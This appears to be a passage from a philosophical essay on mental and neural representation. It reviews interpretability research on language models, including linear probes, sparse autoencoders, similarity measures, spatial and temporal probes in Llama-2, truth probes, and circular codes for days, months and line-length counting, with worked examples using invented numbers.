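The manipulations of the hippocampus made its sequences less orderly. A better test would give a rat a specific false map. Researchers could let the rat learn a maze with several routes. While it rested, they could strengthen the connections between the cells for two distant places, A and D, so that off-line activity passed straight from one to the other. They would then block the rat's usual route. If the rat uses the relations among its cells, it should look for a nonexistent shortcut from A to D. A rat with a damaged hippocampus would make more mistakes, but it would have no reason to look for that shortcut.

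The researchers would have to check that each cell still had the same place field, firing rate and timing within the theta cycle, and that ripples contained as many spikes as before. These checks might not be enough, because groups of neurons may carry information about something through their joint activity, whether or not each neuron is tuned to it (El Gaby 2021). If the cells for A and D began to fire together while the rat was running, their joint firing might be a new and misleading indicator. The new link would therefore have to work only at rest.

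Liu and colleagues came close to this by changing the order of later replay while largely preserving the tuning of single cells and the groups in which they fired. But they removed an order without imposing a new one. Kim and colleagues did impose a specific heading on a fly's brain, one that the fly did not have, but they did not change the ring's connections.

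## What probes and similarity measures show about trained networks

Controlled experiments are easier in trained networks than in brains, because a researcher can record every unit exactly, rerun the same input and set any activation to a chosen value. Most methods for interpreting these recordings suit one of the two accounts better than the other. Probes, descriptions of single units and sparse autoencoders are used to find states that covary with a property, which suits the indicator account. Representational similarity analysis and related measures suit the structural account better because they compare patterns of distances.

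### Reading a property from activations

Suppose a researcher wants to know if a language model tracks whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. She labels a few thousand sentences, runs each through the model and saves the activation vector at one layer. She then trains a probe to predict the labels from most of the vectors and tests it on the rest. The probe is usually linear, meaning it multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds the results.

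Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, explains how the test score sets a minimum for the information in the vectors. Write Z for the property, h for the activation vector and H for uncertainty in bits. L is the probe's average loss, a penalty that is large when the probe gives the right label a low probability. Then

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h) ≥ H(Z) − L

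If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(Z) is 1 bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.7 bits about the subject's number. Harding argues that a probe's success on new sentences also shows that the correlation is exploitable in Shea's sense, because a coincidence in the training sentences would not carry over to new ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that theories based on information explain why probes are relevant to what a model represents.

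Researchers can also describe a single unit by the inputs that activate it most, as Hubel and Wiesel did with cells. But many units in large networks respond to several unrelated properties. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the common explanation that a network stores more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction in activation space, nearly at right angles to the others.

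A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for such directions without labels. It learns to rebuild each activation vector x from a long list of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is the strength of that direction for the current input, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding x badly and for using many directions at once, so most strengths are zero for any one input. The researcher then looks at the inputs where a given strength is highest and describes what they have in common.

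*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a direction that Templeton and colleagues found in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The direction was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text mentioning it in any of several languages. A direction for bridges, or for famous landmarks, would also have been active for these inputs. Templeton and colleagues therefore also checked that the direction was most strongly active only when the bridge was present in the input.

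A list of directions can fail to show the order among them. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a curve in a language model on which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end, through "car", to "wire" at the other. An autoencoder split this curve into 23 directions. Their labels, such as "Words beginning with 'Hor'" and "Tokens starting with 'Por'", may each describe a direction fairly, but none refers to rhyme.

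### Comparing patterns of distances

The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced representational similarity analysis in 2008. A researcher gives a network a set of inputs, records an activation vector for each and computes the distance between every pair of vectors. Twenty inputs give a list of 190 distances. She then makes a second list for the same pairs, which might contain distances in the world, people's judgements of similarity or distances between patterns of brain activity. She correlates the two lists, often using only the ranks of the distances. The correlation measures Shepard and Chipman's second-order isomorphism, and she can compute it without matching individual units to neurons.

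Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares dot products. First subtract each unit's average activation. Let Kᵢⱼ be the dot product of one network's vectors for inputs i and j, and Mᵢⱼ the dot product of the other network's vectors for the same inputs. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼMᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Mᵢⱼ²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. The result is 1 when the two patterns are the same apart from scale.

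### Four positions in three codes

A small invented example shows what each family of methods can miss. Three networks track which of four evenly spaced positions, numbered 0 to 3, an object occupies. One uses a line code, in which a single unit's activation equals the position number. Another has four units, each of which is on at only one position, so position 1 gives (0, 1, 0, 0).

A linear probe reads the position perfectly from both codes. For the separate units, it uses the weights 0, 1, 2 and 3:

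position = 0u₀ + 1u₁ + 2u₂ + 3u₃

The order of the positions is in the probe's weights, which the probe learned from the researcher's labels. Nothing in the network with the separate-unit code puts position 1 between positions 0 and 2. Measuring the distances between positions reveals the difference, because every pair is equally far apart in that code.

Researchers have developed controls for this problem. In one, the control task that Harding describes, they shuffle the labels and retrain the probe. Suppose we relabel positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 2, 0, 3 and 1. A probe on the separate units can learn new weights and still predict every label correctly. On the line code, the best straight line through the new labels is flat, so the probe predicts 1.5 for every position. The probe on the separate units would have succeeded with any labels, so its success with the original ones was not evidence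 of order.

Another control is to leave one position out of training. If we leave out position 3, the probe on the line code still learns that the label equals the activation, so it correctly predicts 3. With the separate units, the unit for position 3 is off throughout training, so the training data don't determine its weight. A probe that keeps its weights as small as possible sets this weight to zero and predicts the average of the other labels, which is 1.

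The third network, which illustrates what distances can miss, has four units with overlapping tuning curves, so position 0 produces the activations (1, 0.5, 0, 0), position 1 produces (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), and so on.

| | Line | Separate units | Overlapping units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from position 0 to position 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.87 |
| Distance from position 0 to position 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
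| Distance from position 0 to position 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
| Linear probe, all positions in training | Perfect | Perfect | Perfect |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | Always predicts 1.5 | Perfect | Perfect |
| Prediction for position 3 when training omits it | 3 | 1 | 1.64 |

The distances among the overlapping units have a rank correlation of 0.95 with the real distances, but they would play no part in the network's behaviour if a lookup table controlled it. The probe's prediction of 1.64 shows that a poor result on a left-out position does not prove that a code lacks order.

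Distances between activations can also fail to reveal an order that the code contains. Suppose the line code gains a second unit whose activation is 10 at positions 1 and 3 and 0 at the others, perhaps because the lights are on there. Position 0 is then at a distance of 2 from position 2 but about 10 from position 1. A similarity measure would show little resemblance to the real layout, but a linear probe could still read the position by giving the new unit zero weight.

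### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used linear probes to test whether Llama-2 language models represent where places are. They ran 39,585 place names through the models, saved the activation vector at the end of each name and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude from these vectors. They repeated this for places in the United States and New York City, and also trained probes to predict the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

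For the largest model, the probe explained 91% of the variation (R² = 0.91) in location for places around the world, 86% for American places and 36% for places in New York. It explained 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the models might have something like the code with separate units. If a model had one direction for each country, a probe could assign each direction the latitude and longitude of that country's centre and place every city roughly in the right spot, even though the model had no information about which countries were neighbours. They therefore trained probes with whole countries left out. They scored each prediction by the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself. Lower is better, and a random guess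 would score 50%.

| Largest Llama-2 model | Error when training includes the group | Error when training omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Countries of the world | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Boroughs of New York | 26.2% | 43.3% |
| Centuries of historical figures | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The probes passed this test much more convincingly for dates than for places. They tended to put a left-out country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the order was in the model, because a hierarchy of regions could produce the same result. For example, if a model had directions for "European" and "Mediterranean", a probe that had never trained on Italian places could still put Rome in roughly the right part of the map.

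"Language Models Represent Space and Time" (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) also reports single neurons whose activations tracked location or date. Fixing one of the date neurons at different values changed the decade that a smaller Llama-2 model predicted for a song, a film and a book. Setting one of the location neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting the word "Europe" after a description of Mount Etna. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron, but it does not show that the model uses a map, because zeroing a simple detector for European places would have the same effect.

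More recently, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asked how much of the probes' success came from the spelling of the names. A place whose name ends in "-ville", for instance, is more likely to be in some countries than others. Counts of short letter sequences in the names explained 61% of the variation in location for the world and 46% for the United States. Garg treats this figure as a floor and measures how much of the remaining range a probe covers:

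share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

With the ceiling set to 1, the share for the world map in the largest model is (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61), or about 77%. For New York, the largest model scores 0.36, which is within the 95% confidence interval for the floor (0.33, interval 0.29 to 0.37). Borough names and street numbers could therefore account for the whole New York result.

This preprint strengthens the case that Llama-2 encodes where places are, beyond what can be inferred from the spelling of their names. But a model with a separate detector for each country would also beat the spelling baseline. Only the test on held-out countries bears on whether the model has an internal map.

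How well a network's activations seem to represent something also depends on which property the researcher probes for. Garg applied the same method to Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where discs change colour during play. A linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was right 74% of the time, less often than a baseline that used who had placed each disc but ignored later colour changes, which reached 80%. When the labels were instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%, against a baseline of 81%.

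### Truth and what correlates with it

Researchers have also trained probes to classify statements as true or false, partly in the hope of detecting lies. According to Williams and colleagues, Azaria and Mitchell presented such a probe in 2023 as a way to extract a model's "internal belief". Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann then found that these probes often learned features that correlated with truth in the training sentences but did not reliably correlate with it in other sentences.

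Four sentences show how this could happen.

| Sentence | True? | Do the city and country match? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | Yes |
| Paris is not in Japan | Yes | No |

A probe trained on sentences like the top two could learn to detect either property and score 100% either way. On sentences like the bottom two, a probe that had learned whether the city and country match would be wrong every time. This is a practical form of the disjunction problem, and more training sentences of the original kind would not solve it.

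Marks and Tegmark responded in 2023 with more varied sets of statements. Garg re-examined their results by training a classifier only on the words and letters of the statements. The classifier was right 97% to 99% of the time on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, so a probe's success within those sets is weak evidence about what the network represents. Transfer to other topics is stronger evidence. After training on number comparisons, the text classifier judged about 49% of Spanish–English translations correctly, which is no better than chance, while the published probes reached 97%. After training on ordinary and negated sentences about cities, the probes judged 96% to 99% of negated translations correctly, and the text classifier again performed at chance.

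These tests rule out simple cues in the wording and the matching of cities with countries as explanations, but not every property that correlates with truth. A direction that tracked what a well-informed writer would assert might give the same results for translations and cities. Statements that are true but widely disbelieved would be a better test.

A probe can also do worse on new data because the inputs contain less information about the property it is meant to detect. Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, and used probes to look for a measure of how precise the studies were overall. When the kind of data changed, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the best R² possible from the same inputs also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The networks recovered a similar share of the available information in both cases, so most of the drop in the probe's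 R² came from the change in the data.

### Do networks converge on the same geometry?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, they become more alike in which things they represent as similar, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They compared language models' vectors for captions with vision models' vectors for the matching images. For each item, they counted how many of its nearest neighbours in one model were also among its nearest neighbours in the other. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, though the scores remained far below the maximum.

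*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) tests whether shared geometry is enough to translate between models. Its method learns to convert one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both models. This would be very hard if the two sets of vectors did not have similar shapes. However, all the models used for this had learned from text, and much of that text may have been similar.

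High similarity scores can also arise by chance. Suppose two networks each represent our four positions with unrelated random vectors across a thousand units. Random vectors this long are all about the same distance apart, so the two patterns of dot products are almost identical and CKA is close to 1. The networks have in common only that both distinguish the positions. CKA also gives the line code and the separate-unit code a score of 0.58, and the score would be the same if the positions were in a different order on the line.

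*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) corrected for such effects by shuffling which vector belonged to which input, to measure how high a score chance alone would produce. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but the models still matched in which items were close neighbours. This supports the more modest claim that different networks tend to give similar vectors to similar things. It doesn't show that any of the networks uses this similarity, and a common cause in the training data could explain the match.

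### Geometry from word counts

Language models often arrange the months of the year in a circle. Goodfire traces this to the training text, where neighbouring months tend to appear in similar contexts. A smaller case with invented numbers shows how a circular arrangement can follow from such statistics. Suppose that the text gives each pair of seasons an association score of 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. A network that learns vectors whose dot products equal these scores could use

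| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 1, 0) |
| Summer | (1, 0, 1) |
| Autumn | (1, −1, 0) |
| Winter | (1, 0, −1) |

The dot product of spring and summer is 1, and that of spring and autumn is 0. The vectors lie at the corners of a square, with neighbouring seasons 1.41 apart and opposite seasons 2 apart. Any other vectors with the same dot products would form a square of the same size, because the dot products fix the distances. The seasons are already in cyclic order around the square, so the network needs no separate instruction that the year is a cycle.

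How often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. Karkada and colleagues proved in 2026 that, in simple models that assign a vector to each word, this regularity is enough to arrange the months' vectors in a circle. The circle appeared even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, presumably because words such as "snow" still linked the winter months. A similar regularity explains why a linear probe can recover the latitude and longitude of cities. Earlier researchers, whom Gurnee and Tegmark cite, had recovered the approximate relative locations of cities from how often their names occur together.

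A network can acquire a structural correspondence without needing it for anything. Suppose a later layer uses the season vectors to estimate how likely the word "snow" is, and calculates its score by multiplying the third number in the vector by −1. Winter scores 1, spring and autumn score 0, and summer scores −1. The layer benefits from the arrangement, because similar vectors lead to similar predictions, but it handles one season at a time and never compares two. On Shea's classification, the vectors would be an organized family for this layer, not a structural representation.

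A network may use the geometry of its representations however that geometry arose. Place cells may become linked because their fields overlap as a rat runs along a track, and the rat's brain could still use those links to plan a route. Likewise, a network that represents the months in a circle could use the circle to work out which month comes five months after October, or it could store the answer to each such question separately. To find out which, researchers have to alter the circle and see how the network's answers change, if at all.

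### What the evidence establishes

Harding proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use this information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation vector to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

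A successful probe meets the information criterion. To test for use, a researcher changes an activation vector so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give almost the same answers as before. If the network uses the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. For example, suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If it gives each 50% after the change, that is good evidence it was using the subject's number. If it switches to "was", the change has probably disturbed something else.

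A common way to approximate this test is to train a linear probe, delete the direction it uses, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the property. Harding points out that a nonlinear probe may still detect it. Deleting a direction can also remove information about other properties that share it. If no intervention can separate two properties, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent.

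A researcher can test for misrepresentation by looking at the network's mistakes. In Harding's example, a language model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it has classified "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, without changing the probes' other outputs. If the model now accepts the sentence, the original activations misrepresented the word.

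*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this criterion on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation do not explain success and failure by themselves. For instance, a model could classify "waltzes" correctly and still go wrong at a later step. This is a fair point about explanation, but the criterion is also meant to show that a state can be incorrect as well as cause an output, and a theory of content needs that distinction.

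| Evidence | Information | Use | Possible misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that passes its controls | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Autoencoder direction active only for one thing | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |
| Distances that match those in the world | Yes, if the match exceeds chance | Not tested | Not tested |
| Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge direction | Needs separate evidence | Some evidence | Not tested |
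| Shifting activations along a truth direction | Needs separate evidence | Good evidence | Indirect evidence |

When Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge direction at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the direction is more than a passive correlate. The result does show that the direction can affect the output, but such a large change may push the activations far outside their normal range and alter other properties too. Marks and Tegmark's experiments were closer to what Harding recommends. According to Williams and colleagues, shifting activations along the truth direction made models treat false statements as true, and shifting them the other way made models treat true statements as false. This suggests what an error would look like, though the researchers created errors instead of correcting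 ones the models had made.

A network can meet all three criteria without using structure. Suppose the network with four separate units has to choose one of four actions, and each unit triggers its own action. The units carry information about position. Silencing a unit makes the network fail at the position it indicates. If the wrong unit comes on, the network takes the wrong action, and switching to the right unit corrects it. The network therefore represents position by Harding's criteria, although no relation among its units affects what it does.

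Williams and colleagues note that researchers could base content on structural correspondences instead. Harding's criteria would then have to apply to the distances between the vectors, and a wrong distance would itself have to count as a misrepresentation.

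## Whether trained networks compute with the arrangement of their activations

A language model that arranges the days of the week or the months in a circle may not need the circle to answer questions about them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to trace a calculation from one layer to the next. They have done this for sums with days and months, and for a task that involves counting characters.

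### Adding days by turning a circle

Number the days from Monday (0) to Sunday (6) and place them in order round a circle, so that each is a seventh of a turn from the next. Counting forward by k days is then a further turn of k/7. Friday is at 4/7 of a turn, so five days after Friday is at

4/7 + 5/7 = 9/7

A full turn leads back to the same place, so 9/7 is the same position as 2/7, which is Wednesday.

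A network can turn a circle by multiplying and adding. Give each angle two coordinates, its cosine and its sine. Friday's are (−0.90, −0.43), and those for five days are (−0.22, −0.97). For any two angles α and β,

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

These formulas give (−0.22, 0.97), which are Wednesday's coordinates.

A lookup table with 49 entries, one for each combination of a day and a number from 1 to 7, would give the same answers without using the order of the days. If Friday and Tuesday swap places on the circle and the labels are updated to match, the table still gets all 49 sums right, because each entry moves with its day. The rotation gets 22 of them wrong. For Friday plus five days, it starts at Friday's new position, 1/7, adds 5/7 and arrives at 6/7, which is Sunday instead of Wednesday.

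Addition by rotation does not need the calendar order, however. Suppose the days go round in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Each day forward is now two sevenths of a turn. To add five days to Friday, we start at 1/7 and rotate by 10/7, which is equivalent to 3/7. This takes us to 4/7, which is Wednesday again. Of the 5,040 ways to put seven days in seven positions, 42 allow addition by rotation if we choose the size of the turns to suit the order.

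An early example of this method comes from small networks trained only on modular addition, in which sums wrap round. Beckmann and Queloz describe how such a network can spend a long time apparently just memorising its training examples and then abruptly begin to solve new ones, a change called grokking. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a network that had grokked used circles to calculate its answers. Their result did not show whether a language model, which learns about days from ordinary text, does the same.

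### Editing the circle in a language model

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) asked language models questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. The same models almost always failed when the sums were written as plain modular arithmetic.

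In both models, the activation vectors for the days lay on a circle, and so did those for the months. To test whether the models used the circle, the researchers trained a linear probe to find it, then moved the point for the day in the question to the position of another day. They replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions, because it might also identify the day and let a "backup" mechanism produce the original answer. For comparison, they replaced the whole vector with the one from a question about the other day.

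In the early layers, moving the point on the circle changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's logit (the score a model converts into a probability) to an average of 2.58 above the original answer's. The researchers also tried positions that the model does not normally produce, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius, and found that the answer depended mainly on the angle.

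The controls make this good evidence that the models can get the day from the circle, but the interventions don't show that the models add by rotating the point around it. A lookup table that used each day's angle as a label would respond in the same way, because moving the point from Friday to Tuesday would select the entry for Tuesday.

### Sums in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced the rest of the calculation in a slightly later model, Llama-3.1-8B. They found that when asked what month is six months after August, the model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of months.

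The model combines the month and the number of months at the last word or symbol of the question, in layer 18. The researchers found a circle of months at the word "August" throughout the model, but they could not reliably find one at that last position until layers 22 to 25. The model therefore computes the sum before the circle that represents the answer appears.

They then copied part of the activation vector from one question to another. When they copied the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Across months, days and hours, this worked at least 40% of the time. Copying in the other direction, from the question about August into an ordinary sum, tended to produce 14 and never produced a month. This succeeded in more than 60% of attempts, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high as successes. Even when the model had answered a question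 about months wrongly, the copied activations often contained the right sum.

The model does use circles for these sums, but the circles represent numbers, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 4, 14 and 24 share a position, while the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find these circles in plain addition, then used them to change the sum in calendar questions. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, and changing it to 6 should produce June instead of July. These changes shifted the answers as expected, but only after the researchers enlarged the circles to ten times their normal size, which suggests that other parts of the vector also influenced the answer.

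In layer 18, 28 units perform most of this computation. Silencing them reduced the model's accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing the other units of the same kind in that layer reduced it only to 86%. Many of the 28 multiply two quantities, one for each number the model is adding. One unit's first quantity is large when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its second is large when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by five. The formulas for rotation require such products, but a unit that responds to one particular combination of remainders also resembles an entry in a small lookup table, so it isn't clear that the model rotates even the number circles.

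Feucht and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the word for the day, in early layers. A model could get the day from its position on that circle, convert it to a number and do the sum elsewhere. But Feucht and colleagues' results do undermine the claim that the calendar circle is the basic unit of the calculation, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, the only model they studied. They did not work out how the model converts 14 to February.

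### What kind of representation rotation needs

If a network adds days by rotation, as the small networks did, the days on its circle are probably only inputs to a computation, which makes them an organized system in the division between nominal, organized and structural systems. Rotation resembles Shea's example of a neuron that adds the firing rates of two others. "Friday plus five" and "Monday plus two" combine different pairs of angles, but both give Wednesday. The network uses both angles in each sum, but it does not have to respond to how they compare, and it does not compare one day with another.

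The unusual order that begins Monday, Friday, Tuesday makes the classification less certain. Rotation works perfectly in that order, but Monday's nearest neighbours are Friday and Thursday, so similar vehicles do not stand for days that are close together in the week. Shea discusses only similarity because it covers the standard examples, and he allows that other relations within a family might also count as organization. Rotation seems to be such a case. It requires that the same number of days always corresponds to the same turn, wherever the count begins.

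### Counting characters in a line

Many documents have a fixed line width, so a new line begins wherever the next word would not fit. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but a language model receives text as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words identified by numbers. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) examined how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. When they rewrapped prose to widths between 15 and 150 characters, the model predicted the correct breaks with high probability by the third line.

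Researchers averaged the model's activation vectors for each number of characters since the last line break. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, with 95% of their variation in six dimensions. They also found ten directions that were each active over part of the curve, much as place cells are active over parts of a track. A linear probe predicted the count very well (R² = 0.985), even though the averages do not lie on a straight line.

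Deleting these six dimensions from one early layer made the model much worse at predicting line breaks but had little effect on other predictions. The researchers also replaced the average vector for one count with the average vector for another. In one test, the lines were 50 characters wide, the current line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. Swapping the vectors changed whether the model predicted a break.

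To determine how much room is left, the model has to compare the count with the line width, which it does with attention heads. At each token, an attention head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with key vectors computed for that token and those before it. The larger the dot product, the more information the head copies from the token with that key. Here the query carries the current count, and the key at the previous line break carries the line width.

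A simplified head with invented numbers shows why a curve is useful for comparing a count with a width. Counts and widths lie on circles, with six degrees for each character, and the head turns the count forward by eight characters before comparing it with the width. If all the vectors have length 1, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the turned count and the width.

| Count | Width | Characters left | Count × width | Dot product after the turn |
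|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50 | 8 | 2,100 | 1 |
| 32 | 40 | 8 | 1,280 | 1 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | −0.67 |

If the model represented each quantity by its size along a single direction, a dot product would multiply the two numbers. One of the nearly full lines of text would then score higher than the half-empty line and the other would score lower, so no threshold could separate the nearly full lines from the half-empty one. When the quantities are represented on circles, both nearly full lines get the maximum score.

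The heads that Gurnee and colleagues found work similarly. Before one of these heads transforms them, the directions for counts and widths are only weakly aligned, with a cosine of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the direction for each count is almost perfectly aligned with that of a slightly larger width. Another head in the same layer, chosen at random, showed almost no such pattern. Several heads with different offsets work together, because one of them alone would respond similarly whether 5 or 17 characters were left.

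### Attention as a reader of relations

This is a better candidate for structural representation than rotation is. The count and the width are both lengths in characters, and both vectors are available at once. After the head's transformation, the angle between them corresponds to the difference between the two lengths. The head responds to that angle, so in the simplified version, adding ten characters to both the line so far and the line width leaves the dot product unchanged.

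Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, also holds that attention uses relations between vehicles. He contrasts it with a recurrent network, which compresses its past inputs into a single vector and has no operation for computing relations between the vectors of separate inputs. He thinks attention heads make a language model more expressive because they make such relations available to the rest of the computation.

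A dot product can match counts with widths without using an orderly arrangement. Suppose a network had 150 perpendicular directions for counts and 150 more for widths. A head could then learn an arbitrary list of pairs, matching 42 with 50, 43 with 51 and so on, and it would work just as well if the directions were shuffled and the list rewritten. Claude's counts lie almost entirely in six dimensions, which makes such a list impossible. A head transforms vectors linearly, and what a linear transformation does to six independent vectors in a six-dimensional space determines what it does to all the others, so the head can't match the other 144 counts independently. It can align so many pairs only because the curves for counts and widths have compatible shapes.

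The same representations may be only an organized family for other parts of the model. A part that recognised when a line had reached 80 characters would need the count but not its relation to the width. Mallory thinks that a language model contains several formats and some of its representations are purely nominal.

### Steering along a curve

If intermediate points on a curve have intermediate meanings, moving an activation vector along the curve should change a model's output gradually. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions about days, months, letters and ages. They averaged the activation vectors at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For each pair of answers, they moved the activation from one to the other in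 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line, and averaged the results over 16 questions.

Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the model's most likely answer passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, whereas along straight lines it tended to jump between answers that were not neighbours. The researchers also fitted a curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities and measured how far each path strayed from it. In a separate test, they searched for activations that would produce a path along this output curve. R² measures how closely those activations followed the original activation curve, and the last column gives the same measure for a straight line.

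| Task | Straying from ordinary outputs, curve | Straying, straight line | R² of the activations found | R² of a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Goodfire also reports steering a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Moving the activations along the curve for the car's position moved the car smoothly up and down the hill, while moving them in a straight line passed through states that produced garbled images. The images are the best evidence here. The activation curve also closely matches the curve of the network's "output" probabilities for the car's position, but that match is partly built into the method, because the researchers calculated those probabilities from distances between activations.

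The results for language models show that steering along the curve controls a model's answers better than steering in a straight line, but they are weaker evidence that the model computes with the curve. Layer 28 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, so an activation there affects the output fairly directly. If a vector that late in the model lies halfway between the ones for Tuesday and Wednesday, the model may simply divide its probability between the two words. Even if earlier layers relied on the curve, steering would not show whether the model compares two vectors, because it moves only one at a time.

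### Clusters that work as symbols

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the day-steering experiment at layer 2 of the same model. This time, equal steps around the ring had unequal effects. The output changed little while the activation was near one of the seven days, but quickly as it moved from one day to the next.

They also measured how strongly layer 28 reacted to tiny changes at layer 2, on the ring and around it. The reaction was weakest near the seven days, in regions that extended inwards and outwards like spokes. Earlier research had found that the activations a network normally produces tend to lie where small changes have little effect, so this pattern suggests that the gaps between days are outside the model's usual range. To test whether the pattern arose only because the model has separate words for the seven days, they removed those words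 from the output. The pattern weakened but did not disappear.

Gupta and colleagues then tested whether the gaps between days on the circle represented anything. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early" and "very late" moved a day's activation towards its neighbours, which suggested that the circle represented time continuously. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but Gupta and colleagues found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push outside the plane of the circle made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

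The gaps did not represent uncertainty between two days either. When a sentence said that a flight left "usually" on one day and "sometimes" on another, the activation moved from one day's position straight towards the centre of the ring. In excerpts from web pages, the activations for each day were widely scattered, but most of the scatter came from the surrounding text, which shifted all seven days together. Removing this shared shift left seven clusters.

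Shea had described such a case in general terms. If later processing divides the space of activation vectors into regions and ignores differences within each region, the regions work as symbols, like the signals in a nominal system. The seven days seem close to this, although small changes near a day still have a weak effect.

Shea also allows for mixed cases, in which a cluster represents an item's category and a position within the cluster represents something further about the item, such as its size. The spokes could be an example. The angle identifies the day, and the distance from the centre varies with how definite the sentence is. The spokes would count as a mixed case only if later layers used the distance, which Gupta and colleagues did not test.

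A network could use the arrangement of its activations even if they form only seven clusters, because addition by rotation needs only seven points and nothing between them. Feucht and colleagues provide the best evidence that Llama doesn't use the calendar circle for addition, by tracing how it computes the sum. Gupta and colleagues chose a concept with only seven values, and they note that a continuous one, such as colour, might give different results.

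### Shuffling the arrangement

A more direct experiment would change which day has which position while keeping every day decodable, but this is harder to design than it sounds. Suppose a researcher swaps a network's activation vectors for Tuesday and Friday and leaves the later layers fixed. The network will now answer "Sunday" to "Friday plus five", because the later layers receive exactly what they would have received for "Tuesday plus five". This happens whether those layers use a rotation or a lookup table. Exchanging the seven day vectors cannot distinguish two mechanisms that give the same answers for all of them.

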